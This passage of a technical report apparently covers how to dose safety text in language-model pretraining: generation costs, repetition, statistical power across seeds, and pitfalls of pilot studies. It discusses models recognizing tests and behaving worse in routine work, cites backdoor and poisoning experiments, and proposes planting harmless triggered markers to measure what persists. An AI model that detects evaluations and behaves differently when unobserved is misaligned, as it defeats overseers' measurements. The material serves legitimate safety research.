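Writing the documents is cheap next to training on them repeatedly in a pilot. The cost depends on the price of a GPU and how fast it produces text:

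cost = tokens ÷ tokens per hour × price per hour

Suppose a mid-sized open model writes 2,000 tokens per second on one GPU, or 7.2 million an hour. That speed is an assumption, and the true figure varies a lot with the model. At the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assumed, a million tokens cost about 24 cents:

| Amount | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|
| 420,000 tokens | 10 cents |
| 500 million tokens | $120 |
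| 10 billion tokens | $2,400 |
| 100 billion tokens | $24,000 |

If the team keeps only one draft in four, the largest amount costs nearly $100,000. At the same GPU price, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $640,000, so the cost of writing the dialogue is noticeable at 1 percent but negligible at 500 million tokens. Using a commercial model to write it might cost many times more per token.

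Generating comments on existing documents takes more compute than the comments' length suggests. Minder and colleagues' reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, but the generator first had to process each document up to the point where the comment was inserted. Because these points were random, it processed about half of the documents' 55 billion tokens, roughly ten times as much text as it wrote. However, the team says comments are needed only on web text, not on the mathematics and code that make up much of a modern corpus.

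### Variety and repetition

At the prices above, a team has little reason to save money on writing by repeating a small set of dialogues until it reaches the target dose. Repetition mostly teaches a model the repeated text. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions and their answers in training data and measured how much this inflated the model's score on those questions. Four copies of each raised the score by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Repetition is therefore useful for an attacker who wants one exact response, but the refusal team wants the model to handle new requests.

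There is little evidence on how well repeated safety text works. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, a second pass through the same reflections had little further effect on the model's values, though that pass came only at the end of training. A direct test would compare a model trained once on 100 million tokens of distinct dialogues with one trained ten times on 10 million tokens. If both models handle unfamiliar requests equally well, the team can use the smaller set and check it more carefully.

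Varied text has to differ in content as well as wording. A generator asked for a million refusals will produce many near-copies, with the same apology and the same three or four scenarios. Tice and colleagues used six models to generate text in many forms, from lecture transcripts to film plots, and started from thousands of different situations. For the tracking example, the team could list the people involved, their motives and the means of tracking, then draw a new combination for each dialogue. The team should report both the number of distinct tokens and the number processed.

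### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose the treated model complies with none of 1,000 harmful requests. Its true rate of compliance could still be about 0.3 percent, because a model with rate p passes all 1,000 with probability

(1 − p)^1000

and this falls to 5 percent only at p = 0.003. In a service that gets a million such requests, 0.3 percent is 3,000 harmful answers. Two doses that both score zero may differ by a factor of ten or more in practice.

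Small differences between nonzero rates are also easy to overrate. On 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues' model with documents throughout training made 13.2 percent misaligned choices, and the one with documents only at the end made 15.2 percent. If every question were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.132 × 0.868 ÷ 2,671 + 0.152 × 0.848 ÷ 2,671) ≈ 0.0095

or just under 1 point, which makes the gap about two standard errors. That would barely count as significant. Comparing the models question by question could make the estimate more precise, since both answered the same ones. But the questions came from a limited number of blog posts, essays and transcripts, and those from one source probably resemble each other, so the test contains less information than 2,671 separate questions would. Measured by the spread over the eight versions of the prompt, the gap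 is only 1.2 standard errors.

None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs, which can be large for behavior learned from a small amount of text. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, for example, varied widely between random seeds. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but that may apply more to average loss and benchmark scores than to this kind of behavior.

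If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per dose needed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

With σ at 2 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes three runs per dose, or slightly more because the formula underestimates the number of runs when it is this small. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 16 runs per dose. For models of 6.9 billion parameters, comparing two doses would take 32 full runs and 640,000 GPU hours, and cost over $1.1 million. A team that can't afford this should assume it can't detect a 2-point difference and choose the cheaper dose.

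Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. In *Learned, Then Lost*, each treated run has a twin with the same seed, and the two are bit-for-bit identical until the planted passage appears. The experiment uses eight seeds for each of its four conditions. Subtracting the twin's result removes the chance variation the two runs share. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs half as many pairs as it would if the results were uncorrelated. The benefit could be smaller with refusals scattered through the whole run, since the twins would start to diverge almost immediately.

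Repeating the short pilot runs with the data in a different order takes much less compute, at 360 GPU hours each. These repeats share the same early training, so they underestimate the variation between complete runs. If their results still differ, a single full run isn't enough to answer the question.

### How a pilot can mislead

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The test resembles the training text | The benefit shrinks on new subjects, in open conversation or in tasks with tools |
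| The test is saturated | The untreated model already scores almost perfectly, and every dose looks the same |
| There is only one seed | Results jump up and down as the dose rises, or a repeat run changes the ranking |
| Dose and timing change together | Larger doses also start earlier or end later, and the ranking changes when the schedule is fixed |
| The model recognizes the test | It mentions being tested in its reasoning, or behaves worse when the same choice comes up in routine work |

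Documents about AI systems facing dilemmas carry a particular risk of teaching a model to recognize tests. A model trained on many of them may get better at spotting artificial dilemmas as well as at choosing the right action, and both would raise its score. The effect of spotting tests would grow with the dose and look like an ordinary dose-response curve. To check for this, the team can ask each model whether a prompt is a test. If the treated models answer yes more often, the team should give more weight to scenarios hidden in ordinary tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak for this to matter much, which is another reason to be careful about applying pilot results to a stronger model.

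Multiple-choice tests have a problem of their own. Some models tend to pick the first option whatever it contains. Researchers usually average over both orders, but this doesn't remove the effect. If a model ignores the content on a share b of questions and otherwise chooses badly at rate r, its measured rate is

b ÷ 2 + (1 − b) × r

If two models both have r = 20 percent, one that always considers the content scores 20 percent, while one that ignores it on a fifth of the questions scores 26 percent. Tice and colleagues picked prompts that kept this bias small, but it was largest in their untreated model, so their results may slightly exaggerate the benefit of the documents.

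Fine-tuning can stop a model from answering in the required format. After Minder and colleagues trained their models on chemistry, the models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the team had to supply the first words of the answer. Without that correction, the failure could have been mistaken for a change in values.

### Planting harmless markers in large runs

A pilot on a small model can't show what lasts through 10 trillion tokens and a full post-training pipeline. Developers could test this with the harmless backdoors that Zhang and colleagues propose for large runs, at very little extra cost because they are training the model anyway.

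*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gives examples of suitable behaviors, though it uses them for a different purpose and in reinforcement learning. When a random code appears in a document, the model adds a row of emoji, an odd pattern of punctuation or an invented signature to its answer. The marker comes near the beginning of the answer, so that even a short one contains it.

For the 10-trillion-token run, the team could use 20 random triggers, each with its own marker, and plant five at each of four doses: 25, 250, 2,500 and 25,000 documents per trigger. At 500 tokens per document, the total is about 70 million tokens, or 0.0007 percent of the corpus. Using five triggers per dose lets the team measure how much the result depends on the particular trigger. Measuring how much it varies between training runs would still require repeated runs, since all five triggers share one run.

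Planting many things at once seems safe if they are unrelated. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments together, which changed 1.8 percent of the training text in total and had negligible effects on each other. They also developed a way to check for such interactions beforehand by continuing to train an existing model. Twenty similar markers are more likely to interfere, because a model might learn to give a strange answer to any strange code. The team can check for this by testing the model with codes that were never planted. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor in a similar way, with a string that resembled the trigger.

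Triggered markers would show how long a rare association lasts and whether the required number grows with the corpus. For a disposition like refusing, the team would also need habits without a trigger, such as ending every recipe with advice on storing leftovers. Ordinary recipes rarely include such advice, so the habit has to compete with them, and normal post-training is unlikely to reward it. A few such habits, each on a different subject and at a different dose, would give the closest thing to a dose-response curve for a disposition at full scale. Refusals would probably need less text than these habits because post-training also teaches refusals.
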